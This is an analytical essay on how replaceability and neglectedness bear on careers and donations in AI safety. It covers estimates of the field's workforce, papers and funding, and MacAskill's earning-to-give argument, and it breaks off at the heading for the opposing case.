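# Replaceability and Neglectedness in AI Safety as the Field Grows

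## What replaceability and neglectedness mean

People use replaceability and neglectedness to estimate how much difference their own work or money would make. Replaceability is how far someone else would have produced the same result if you had not taken a particular job, grant or other scarce place. Neglectedness is how few people already work on a problem and how little money it receives, which people treat as a sign of how much one more person or dollar would add. Both ideas spread through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which careers and donations do the most good. Some members applied them early to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

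When hardly anyone worked on AI safety, a newcomer who asked about either replaceability or neglectedness tended to get the same answer, that their help counted for a lot because few others would do the work. In a larger field the two answers can differ, so the definitions have to be kept separate.

### Counterfactual impact

Replaceability and neglectedness are both based on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the usual example of a surgeon in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a counterfactual impact of fewer than 100 lives, because if they had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and operated on many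 of the same patients.

How much smaller depends on the alternative, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the runner-up, the candidate whom the hospital would otherwise have hired, would have saved 95 people. Then the surgeon's counterfactual impact is 5 lives. Suppose instead that the hospital could have found nobody else, and that the remaining surgeons could have fitted in only 40 of the operations. Now it is 60. If the runner-up was in fact the better surgeon and would have saved 103, it is minus 3. The surgeon does exactly the same work in each case. (These sums also leave out what the runner-up does after losing the job, and what the surgeon would have done in some other career, both of which belong in a full account.)

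*Replaceability* (Kaufman, 2012) describes a case of complete replacement. A surgeon would perform two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in total, but she tires of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat more while the hospital recruits, and other surgeons save the roughly 2,000 people she would have saved.

Counterfactual impact can be negative even when the visible result is good. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside, performs CPR and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. If the paramedics had treated the victim, the victim would have recovered fully. The article applies the same reasoning to a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of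 national income, so the donors would most likely have given that £1,000 to another charity eventually. The fundraiser's impact is therefore the difference between what the two charities achieve with the money, which is negative if the fundraiser's charity is less effective.

### The average and the margin

Another mistake is to estimate the value of joining a profession by dividing everything it achieves by the number of people in it. That gives the average value of a member. Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal value, which is the value one more member would add, and the two can differ greatly.

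80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, by a former British doctor, compares the average doctor's impact with that of one additional doctor. For the average, he credited medical care with a share of the gains in British health and divided by the number of doctors, which gave about 70 lives saved per career. To estimate the effect of an additional doctor, he compared countries by how many doctors they have and how much ill health they suffer, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Each DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The burden falls steeply over the first 50 doctors per 100,000 people and then barely changes. Britain has about 300 per 100,000, and on the fitted curve one more lowers the yearly burden from 26,678 DALYs per 100,000 people to 26,673. Five DALYs a year over a 40-year career makes 200. At 30 DALYs to a life, that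 is about seven lives, a tenth of the average.

The estimate of seven is shaky. Rich countries have more doctors and are also healthier for other reasons, and when the author controlled for factors such as wealth and education, the effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. His explanation for the gap is more reliable than the estimate. When he left clinical practice, the remaining doctors took over the most important work he would have done and dropped the least important work of their own, so patients lost only the lowest-priority work. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. Each additional person or dollar tends to add less than the one before because people take the best opportunities first.

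### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Neglectedness is part of the ITN (importance, tractability, neglectedness) framework for comparing whole problems. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted that version, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

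Donors and job-seekers want to know how much good an extra person or dollar would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits this into three ratios because the whole is hard to estimate in one go. The right-hand column below gives their values for an invented problem that 200 people already work on.

| Factor | Ratio | Invented problem |
|---|---|---|
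| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved | 10,000 units of good for each 1% solved |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources | 0.1% solved for each 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person | 0.5% increase for each extra person |

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person, because the other units cancel. "Percentage of the problem solved" is in the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, and "percentage increase in resources" is in the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness. For the invented problem, the product is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 500 units of good per extra person.

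The neglectedness ratio is one divided by the resources already devoted to a problem. If *R* people work on the problem, one more person enlarges the workforce by 1/*R*, which is 0.5% for 200 people and 0.05% for 2,000. The newcomer's contribution then drops from 500 units to 50, assuming that a 1% increase in resources still solves the same share of the problem in the bigger field. This is an assumption about how fast returns diminish. The ratio is undefined when nobody works on the problem, because *R* is zero.

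Because the middle terms cancel, a small workforce has no value of its own in the calculation. Someone who could directly estimate the good done by an extra person, say from the measured results of a vaccination programme, would not need to count the people already working on the problem. Neglectedness is a proxy for use when a direct estimate isn't possible, and it can mislead. 80,000 Hours treats it as a good sign only where others have ignored a problem for bad reasons. Few institutes work on the causes of physical ageing, for example, but one reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

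Funders use the same criteria less formally. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, compares cancer with tuberculosis in *Strategic Cause Selection*. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but receives roughly 100 times as much research money each year (over $80 billion against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death. This gap is a reason to look into tuberculosis research, but it doesn't mean the next dollar there does twelve times as much good, since that also depends on what the dollar can buy in each field. The foundation adds that it still finds valuable opportunities in crowded areas when the problem is important enough.

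The cancelling works only if all three ratios refer to the same problem, and people often define the problem differently from one ratio to the next. Lizka Vaintrob gives an example in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in such back-of-the-envelope calculations. An analyst might measure the importance of "improving institutional decision-making" by the benefit of better decisions at institutions everywhere, but count as resources only the people who use that phrase for their work. Many others also help institutions decide better, so the problem looks far more neglected than it is. The opposite error can occur when a count of everyone working in a popular area hides an important part of it that few people work on. Vaintrob also warns that a problem can be widely discussed without receiving much investment.

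Neglectedness can also differ depending on whether it is measured in money or people. In 80,000 Hours' scoring rubric, $10 million a year and 100 full-time staff earn the same neglectedness score. If the two measures disagree, the rubric uses the one that makes the problem look more crowded. A problem with $10 billion and 1,000 workers is therefore scored on its funding, even though it might lack skilled workers.

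### A crowded job and a crowded field

Replaceability concerns one post and the people who might fill it, whereas neglectedness concerns a whole problem and the resources already devoted to it. The two are often related, since, as 80,000 Hours points out, it is more likely in a crowded area that someone else would soon have done what you did. But they are separate effects. 80,000 Hours' *The difference between true and tangible impact* notes that plenty of able people would take a doctor's job if you did not, and also that one more doctor adds less than an early one did because there are already thousands.

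The estimate of seven lives applies to an additional doctor. British medical schools have a basically fixed number of places and more applicants than they can take, so if a would-be student never applies, another applicant gets the place and the number of doctors stays the same. For this reason, the former doctor who made the 80,000 Hours estimate thought the figure should be cut at least in half again for anyone still deciding whether to apply.

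A field can be neglected even when its advertised jobs attract many applicants. Imagine that 40 people study a fungus that threatens a staple crop. A foundation pays for one more post, 300 people apply, and the best two are almost equally good. The field grows to 41 people whichever of the two gets the job. The field's neglectedness is an excellent reason for the foundation to create the post, but the successful applicant adds only the small difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done in the job, plus anything useful the runner-up does elsewhere instead.

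A person can also be hard to replace in a field that isn't neglected. Suppose that 100,000 people work on diabetes, and that the team running one large trial has spent two years looking for a statistician who speaks the language of the region where it recruits patients. Only one qualified person applies, and if she turns the job down, it stays empty. She is close to irreplaceable in one of the most crowded fields in medicine, and the field's head count is a poor guide to what her work is worth to that trial.

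The "extra person" in the neglectedness ratio is someone whose arrival increases the workforce by one. Taking a given post may not do this, because someone else might have filled it. The ITN formula has no term for this replaceability. Similarly, a gift adds to a field only to the extent that other donors would not have filled the gap.

### Why early advocates pointed to the size of AI safety

In AI safety, technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they do not. Policy specialists design rules for the companies and governments that build and use these systems, and advocates press for their adoption. Others train newcomers or run the field's organisations, and grantmakers find and judge projects for donors to fund. 80,000 Hours publishes career reviews for most of these paths. The people who first urged others to join the field relied heavily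 on the argument that few people already worked in it. When Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that his foundation would make the subject a major priority, he cited "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". AI Impacts, a group that studies how the transition to advanced AI might unfold, described research on that question as "radically neglected". An early problem profile by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put annual funding at $10 million and guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. On those figures, another $10 million a year would achieve the full reduction. If the field already spent $100 million, doubling the effort would cost ten times as much, and the same $10 million would achieve only a fraction of the reduction.

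## How large AI safety has become

Stephen McAleese went organisation by organisation and estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from about 300 to about 600, and the number of people in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work rose from about 100 to about 500. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the workforce grew by 40% a year. One more person would have enlarged it by 0.25% in 2022 and by 0.09% in 2025, so neglectedness, as the ITN framework measures it, fell by nearly two thirds.

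### The number of people

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and summarises the results. He then looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made an intuitive guess at each organisation's FTEs. At AI companies, he tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety, and estimated 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

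People from some of the listed organisations told McAleese that his estimates were too low or too high. He had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, at 10, but a member counted about 18. He had put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice. Such errors partly cancel out. McAleese published two slightly different versions of the count, with totals of 1,109 and 1,104.

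The omissions are a bigger problem. Commenters pointed out that McAleese had missed many Chinese institutes, along with university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a self-described AI safety organisation. He agreed that he had estimated the staff of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* suggests for the same reason that 1,100 may be an undercount, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. If that rough estimate is right, one more person adds something like 0.03% to the field's workforce, a third of what McAleese's count implies.

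McAleese's company figures also look low. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made her own tally of safety staff at the leading AI companies. She found about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, some 200 of them at OpenAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column. McAleese had 105 at the first three companies, including governance staff, and only 25 at OpenAI. Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear and may include people who deal with abusive users or write company policy. Even if her figure is right, using it instead of his would raise the total only to about 1,400. Most of the gap between 1,100 and "a few thousand" would have to come from universities and from organisations that don't call their work AI safety.

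The growth between 2022 and 2025 is less certain than either total, because McAleese didn't count the same things both times. His 2025 list includes more organisations. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in one version, 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only about 100 non-technical people in all. (One commenter who went through the 2022 list thought 55 was closer.) Some of those organisations have hired since then, but he had evidently left others out. The technical counts are biased the other way, towards understating growth, because the 2022 count included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees under "other", a category he dropped in 2025.

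Some of the growth is certainly real. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for 135 FTEs in the 2025 lists, and none existed in 2022.

McAleese's estimates for earlier years are the least reliable. In 2025 he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. A researcher who had been around in 2015 objected that the figure for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. The assumption inflates the early estimates and so understates growth, which probably explains why his fitted rate for technical researchers is only 21% a year when his two counts imply 26%.

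If his fitted growth rates held (21% for technical work and about 30% for the rest), the field would have roughly 1,400 FTEs in 2026. This extrapolation could easily be too low, since 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in the field that year.

Older estimates were also uncertain. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 FTEs to 400. The earlier estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, which includes almost every figure since proposed for 2022.

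### The number of papers

In 2026, a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, collected all 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety (meaning misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The largest subject among these was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

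| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, but the conferences themselves grew more than fourfold over the same period. The share of papers that are about safety is therefore the better measure, and it rose 25-fold. The 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. The 2026 share is still comparable with earlier years because the three conferences have similar proportions of safety papers, but the total of 999 will rise when NeurIPS is added.

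The model sees only titles and abstracts, so its classifications depend on how researchers describe their own work. If safety has become a more fashionable reason to give for a paper on, say, robustness to adversarial inputs, some of the increase is a change in wording. The team acknowledges that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. It did not score how much each paper bears on catastrophic risk because it found language models bad at judging this. The data also leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

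Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold, while McAleese's count of technical researchers only doubled. Most of the extra papers must therefore have come from people he didn't count, and the team's check of affiliations supports this. They searched the first pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model confirm each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Papers with a link multiplied 30-fold, but they account for only about 15% of the total increase.

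The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to about 17%, which hardly changes the result. A longer list of organisations might change it more, and so would including the blog posts and reports that dedicated safety groups often publish instead of conference papers. Still, the correction would have to be very large for the field's own institutions to account for most of the growth. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is by far the most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, and it appears in just 120 of the papers from all eight years.

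This makes *R* in the neglectedness ratio hard to estimate. The outside researchers belong in it only if their papers address the same problem rather than just using its vocabulary. Some probably do and others don't, but a classifier that doesn't score relevance to catastrophic risk can't measure the proportions.

### The amount of money

Philanthropic funders gave AI safety roughly $550 million in 2025, based on adding up individual funders' grants, some published and some estimated. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed another $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. The Coefficient figure excludes unpublished grants but includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so it could be too low or too high. A little of the total is counted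 twice because some funders give to others.

The corresponding forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much. They include $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million through Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025. The last two figures are guesses, one made by doubling Longview's total for the first half of the year and the other based on the OpenAI Foundation's early grants.

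Spending by companies and governments is much harder to establish. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an AI risk wiki, has estimates for 2025:

| Source of money | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI companies' own safety work | $400–700 million |
| Philanthropy | $150–250 million |
| Governments | $100–200 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million |
| Total | $700 million–$1.25 billion |

The philanthropy row is less than half the sum of the funders' grants, which is a reason to doubt the other rows too. The company row is the largest and the most doubtful. *Safety Research & Resources*, another page on the same wiki, lists company spending as undisclosed and gives a total of only $250–400 million. Its figure for government programmes, about $160 million, matches the sums it lists for the American, British and Canadian safety institutes but excludes the €100 million or more it lists for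 carrying out the EU's AI Act. It gives these sums with a starting year but no end date, so they may cover several years.

Replacing the wiki's philanthropy row with the $550 million brings the 2025 total to between $1.1 billion and $1.55 billion. The true total is probably somewhat lower, because grants from the other sources that pay for university safety research are counted twice. Only the philanthropic figure is based on grants traceable to particular funders. That figure alone is 55 times the $10 million a year in Wiblin's early problem profile, so the field's funding is far less neglected than it was.

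Estimates of how crowded the field is now also differ depending on whether they are based on money or people. 80,000 Hours' scoring rubric treats $100,000 a year as equivalent to one person, so $550 million a year is equivalent to 5,500 people, five times McAleese's count of 1,100 FTEs. Dividing the whole 2025 spending total by his count gives at least $1 million per FTE. Computing costs and multi-year grants explain some of this gap, but its size also suggests that the head count is too low or that the spending estimates cover a wider range of work.

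### Comparisons with other fields and with AI development

80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people it counts in AI safety with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. Those totals include every kind of employee, but each organisation is only one of many in its field, so it is safe to conclude that AI safety is small by comparison. A commenter on McAleese's count cited the 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide, but most of those jobs involve building, installing and running equipment, so this compares an industry with a research field.

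People more often compare spending on safety with spending on AI development. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). This is about 400 times the philanthropic money forecast for AI safety in the same year. However, capital spending is an imperfect measure of spending on AI development, because it includes data centres that also serve ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, but excludes the salaries of AI researchers. Dividing it by the 2025 total for safety gives a ratio of roughly 500 or 650 to 1, but this also mixes years. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

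*Safety Research & Resources* puts the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1. Given the page's own total for safety, capabilities spending would be $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, several times what the four companies are investing. Either the ratio uses a much narrower definition of safety than the total does, or it is wrong.

Ratios of people vary just as widely. In 2022 Benjamin Todd compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of 1 to 1,000. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high, because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art. Olson's tally, as Mentat reports it, puts safety staff at 3.4% of the workforce at four companies, or one in 29, but that workforce includes salespeople and lawyers. In 2026, one in 12 papers at the machine-learning conferences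 was about safety. This is the most reliable of these figures, since one procedure sorted all the papers, but it is a poor guide to research at companies, which don't publish much of their most advanced work. Even the share of safety research in what they do publish is hard to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds a clear decline at Anthropic and a slight rise at Google DeepMind, and suggests that Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams have started publishing more.

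The ITN formula doesn't include any of these ratios, so a field of 1,100 people counts as equally neglected whether AI companies invest $70 billion or $700 billion. The ratios matter only if faster AI development makes the safety problem larger or harder, for example by giving researchers less time to study each new system. That is plausible, but it is a claim about importance and tractability, and it needs its own evidence.

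## The case for discounting work that someone else would do

On one view, doing work that someone else would have done anyway makes little difference, however valuable the work is. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, used this view in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Which field of law should you go into* (2013) to argue for earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income to the best causes.

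### MacAskill's argument for earning to give

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) compares two careers open to a hypothetical graduate, Sophie. She could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world, earning $50,000 a year. Or she could take a job paying $150,000, donate $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. He asks which career does more good and leaves aside whether she has a duty to choose it.

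As a charity worker, Sophie saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps someone who would save nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life a week. Someone else would also take the lucrative job if she didn't, but most people in such jobs give away little of their income, and rarely to the best causes, so nearly all the good her donations do depends on her. Her donations let charities hire additional people instead of changing who fills an existing job.

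MacAskill has three other arguments for donating, which would hold even if nobody could replace Sophie at the charity:

- **Pay.** Her $100,000 covers two charity salaries, so she can pay for someone to do the job she turned down and for one more worker.
- **The flexibility of money.** She can give to the best charity she knows of, but can work only for one that offers her a job. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in the developing world produce 60 times as much benefit as the median programme for the same resources.
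- **Uncertainty about causes.** Over 30 years she will probably change her mind about which problem matters most, and it is easier to redirect donations than to change profession.

He guesses, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate's donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. He also assumes that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. By his calculation, donating then does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good as taking the charity job.

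Replaceability contributes only a factor of two to this result. If nobody else would have done the graduate's charity work, donating would still come out 20 times better. (With Sophie's figures, where nine tenths of the benefit would have happened anyway, donating would come out 200 times better.) The calculation leaves out uncertainty about causes. Its largest number, the ten, comes from the difference between charities. That number drops out for someone whose job offer is from an organisation she would otherwise have donated to, so for her donating comes out 4 times better. Replaceability therefore matters more to the decision for people who can already get a job at one of the organisations they most admire.

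### Singer's version and the four premises

*Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism* (Mouser, 2023) quotes a similar argument from a 2015 book by the philosopher Peter Singer. If a charity offers you a job, it presumably thinks you are the best applicant, but the next-best is unlikely to be much worse, so you are "largely replaceable". If you go into finance instead and give the charity half your earnings, it can employ two workers it could not otherwise have afforded.

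Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the 2012 article about the surgeon who retires early, did roughly this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, he earned $250,000 as a software engineer at Google and gave away half, nearly enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each. 80,000 Hours adds that there may not have been any good chief executives who needed funding in the areas he cared about. In 2022 he left Google to work on detecting future pandemics.

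In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi argues that a biochemist has no duty to take a valuable lobbying job, partly because her classmates could do it.

MacAskill's and Singer's arguments depend on four premises:

1. If you turn the post down, someone else will fill it.
2. The runner-up would do the job nearly as well as you.
3. If you take the post, the runner-up will do little of value elsewhere.
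4. Nobody else would make the donations that you could make from a high-paying job.

A short formula shows how the premises about the post and the runner-up work together. Let *a* be the good you would do in the post and *p* the probability that the runner-up would fill it if you declined. Let *r* be the good the runner-up would do in the post, and *b* the good the runner-up would do elsewhere. By taking the post you add *a* − *p*(*r* − *b*), before subtracting whatever you would have achieved in another career. In Sophie's case *a* is 10, *p* is 1, *r* is 9 and *b* is 0, which gives one life a week. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

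| Assumption changed | Lives Sophie adds each week |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The post has an even chance of staying empty without her | 5.5 |
| The runner-up would save five lives a week in the post | 5 |
| The runner-up would save six lives a week elsewhere | 7 |

So the discount is large only when someone else would fill the post, would do it well and would otherwise do little of value. The growth of AI safety has affected each of these conditions differently.

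### Whether someone else would fill the post

Some jobs would now almost certainly be filled by someone else if the person who took them had declined. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, based on 2026 interviews with people trying to enter the field and people who hire for it, describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one special projects position. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed qualified to advance.

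The number of applications is weak evidence by itself, though, because low acceptance rates have become common in online hiring. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, a job advertisement from an AI policy research organisation, mentions choosing the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications, or 0.2%. The payroll company Deel hired about the same share of its 1.3 million applicants in a year, according to Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026). Recruiters in the AI safety interviews also complained about AI-generated applications, and one had met candidates who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs.

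It is more useful to know how many applicants an organisation would have accepted. MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, publishes unusually detailed figures. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 1,184 in its sixth cohort to 2,210 in its tenth, with some dips in between. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, had about 17 applicants for every offer, but that mentors ranked only 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list, one reserve for every two offers. Some mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names, so there were probably more than 63 usable replacements. Even so, there were far fewer likely replacements than applicants.

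A programme can also be very selective and still have empty places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety (2026)*, a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also tend to take fewer people than they have room for. Someone who gets into one of these programmes doesn't take another person's place, and if she declines, the programme may have one more vacancy.

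The same is true of some jobs. The review suggests, based on anecdotes, that many openings for generalists, who run organisations and programmes rather than do research, attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody who meets the employer's expectations. The interviews describe positions that stay open for months and employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. But the person who eventually fills a long vacancy may still be replaceable. If the employer would have found someone equally good six months later, taking a three-year job adds only six months of work.

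Reducing Suffering's *Why activists should consider making lots of money* attributes the variation between jobs to labour supply. When one more person looks for a certain kind of work, wages fall slightly. In work that nearly anyone could do, others quickly leave for other jobs, and total employment hardly changes. In work that people are slower to leave, wages fall further, and total employment rises by an appreciable fraction of one worker. This assumes that employers respond to lower wages by hiring more people, which a nonprofit with a grant for one post may not do.

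### Whether the runner-up is nearly as good

MATS (2026) compared fellows' application data with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted admission well, but across three cohorts they had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. If selectors can't predict performance well, being chosen is only weak evidence that you would do better than the next person on the list.

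This supports Singer's assumption for people near the cut-off, but it doesn't show that fellows are all about equally good. The fellow and the runner-up may differ a great deal, even though selectors often can't tell in advance which is better. The comparison also includes only people who got in, and mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of research ability, so applications may reveal more about the whole pool than these percentages suggest.

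An outstanding candidate is harder to replace than a borderline one when an organisation fills many places at once. Suppose GovAI chooses 30 people from 15,000 applicants. If one withdraws, the other 29 already have places, so the 31st-ranked applicant takes the free place. With so many applicants, the 31st is probably almost as good as the 30th, but the difference between the 31st and the first is larger.

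More applicants should therefore strengthen the case for discounting the work of people who narrowly got in, if the additional applicants are qualified. The case is weaker for senior posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that experienced researchers who can supervise others are scarce, and a runner-up who still needs supervision is a poor substitute for one of them.

### What the runner-up would do instead

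MacAskill's example assigns no value to what the rejected candidate does next. This may be roughly right for some applicants to AI safety organisations, at least as far as AI safety is concerned. The review of hiring warns that the field may be losing promising people because selection is partly random and programmes do little to refer rejected candidates to other programmes. If the runner-up would have left the field, taking her place adds much less to the field than the value of the new fellow's own work.

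The field's growth has given runners-up more alternatives. Someone whom MATS turns down can apply to a similar fellowship with different criteria, or to MATS again. MATS finds that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. Rejection may delay these people by only several months, so the discount should be smaller. But the other programmes are selective too, so a runner-up who joins one may displace someone else. For this reason, Todd (2012) criticised calculations that stop at the first replacement in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*.

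Rejected applicants may also have useful work to return to. The professionals interviewed in 2026 had an average of 15 years' experience in areas including government, law and healthcare. If one of them goes back to running a good public health programme, *b* in the formula is well above zero, even though the work has nothing to do with AI.

### Whether someone else would make the donations

Donations can be replaceable in two ways. Whoever would have taken your high-paying job might give as much as you, or another donor might fund the project you want to support. MacAskill answers the first possibility by pointing out that most people in lucrative jobs give little. That answer is weaker at Anthropic. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half the staff there take part in a share donation programme, and that the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge.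 If an Anthropic employee who earns to give had not taken the job, the person hired instead might well have donated too.

The second possibility has become more important since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. At the closing price on November 23, the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were worth about $144 billion in total. Its founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

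Much of this money will go to other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that nonprofits in global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of it, and quotes Singer calling it a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. But 1% of $144 billion would be more than two and a half times what philanthropists gave AI safety in 2025. If new donors would fund the same organisations as someone who is earning to give, her donations do less than MacAskill's argument assumes. They still free the larger donors' money for the next project on those donors' lists, so their value is the value of that project.

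Timing also matters, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Kaufman (2025) suggested in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that individuals' donations would be worth more before the new money arrived. Some organisations may stay short of money even afterwards, which would make their small donors harder to replace. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The article also says that little of the new money is likely to reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI.

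The value of a donation also depends on whether employers can find people to hire. Earning to give is most useful when money is short and able applicants are plentiful, because each gift can employ a runner-up who would otherwise have had no job in the field. If employers already have money but can't find suitable people, a further gift may employ nobody. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks earning to give is most worth considering for areas that lack funding more than talent.

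The table below adapts MacAskill's calculation to include these changes. Its last two rows use invented percentages and assume that large donors would have covered half the gift and that a donor can pay for one worker instead of two, since GovAI offers $120,000 to $136,000 for a junior hiring job in Washington. Like MacAskill's calculation, the table leaves out the value of what replaced workers or donors do elsewhere.

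| Case | Workers funded | Effectiveness of charity funded, relative to employer | Share of gift others would not have made | Share of job's benefit others would not have produced | Good done by donating ÷ good done by working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's figures | 2 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 40 |
| The same, but the employer is as good as the charity | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 4 |
| AI safety post with a strong runner-up | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
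| AI safety post that would stay empty | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

If a strong runner-up would otherwise take the job, donating does five times as much good as taking it, even though large donors would have covered half the gift. Taking the job would do more good only if they would have covered more than 90% of it. If the job would otherwise stay unfilled, taking it does twice as much good as donating, and probably more, because an organisation that can't fill its existing jobs may have little use for the money.

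## The case against the discount

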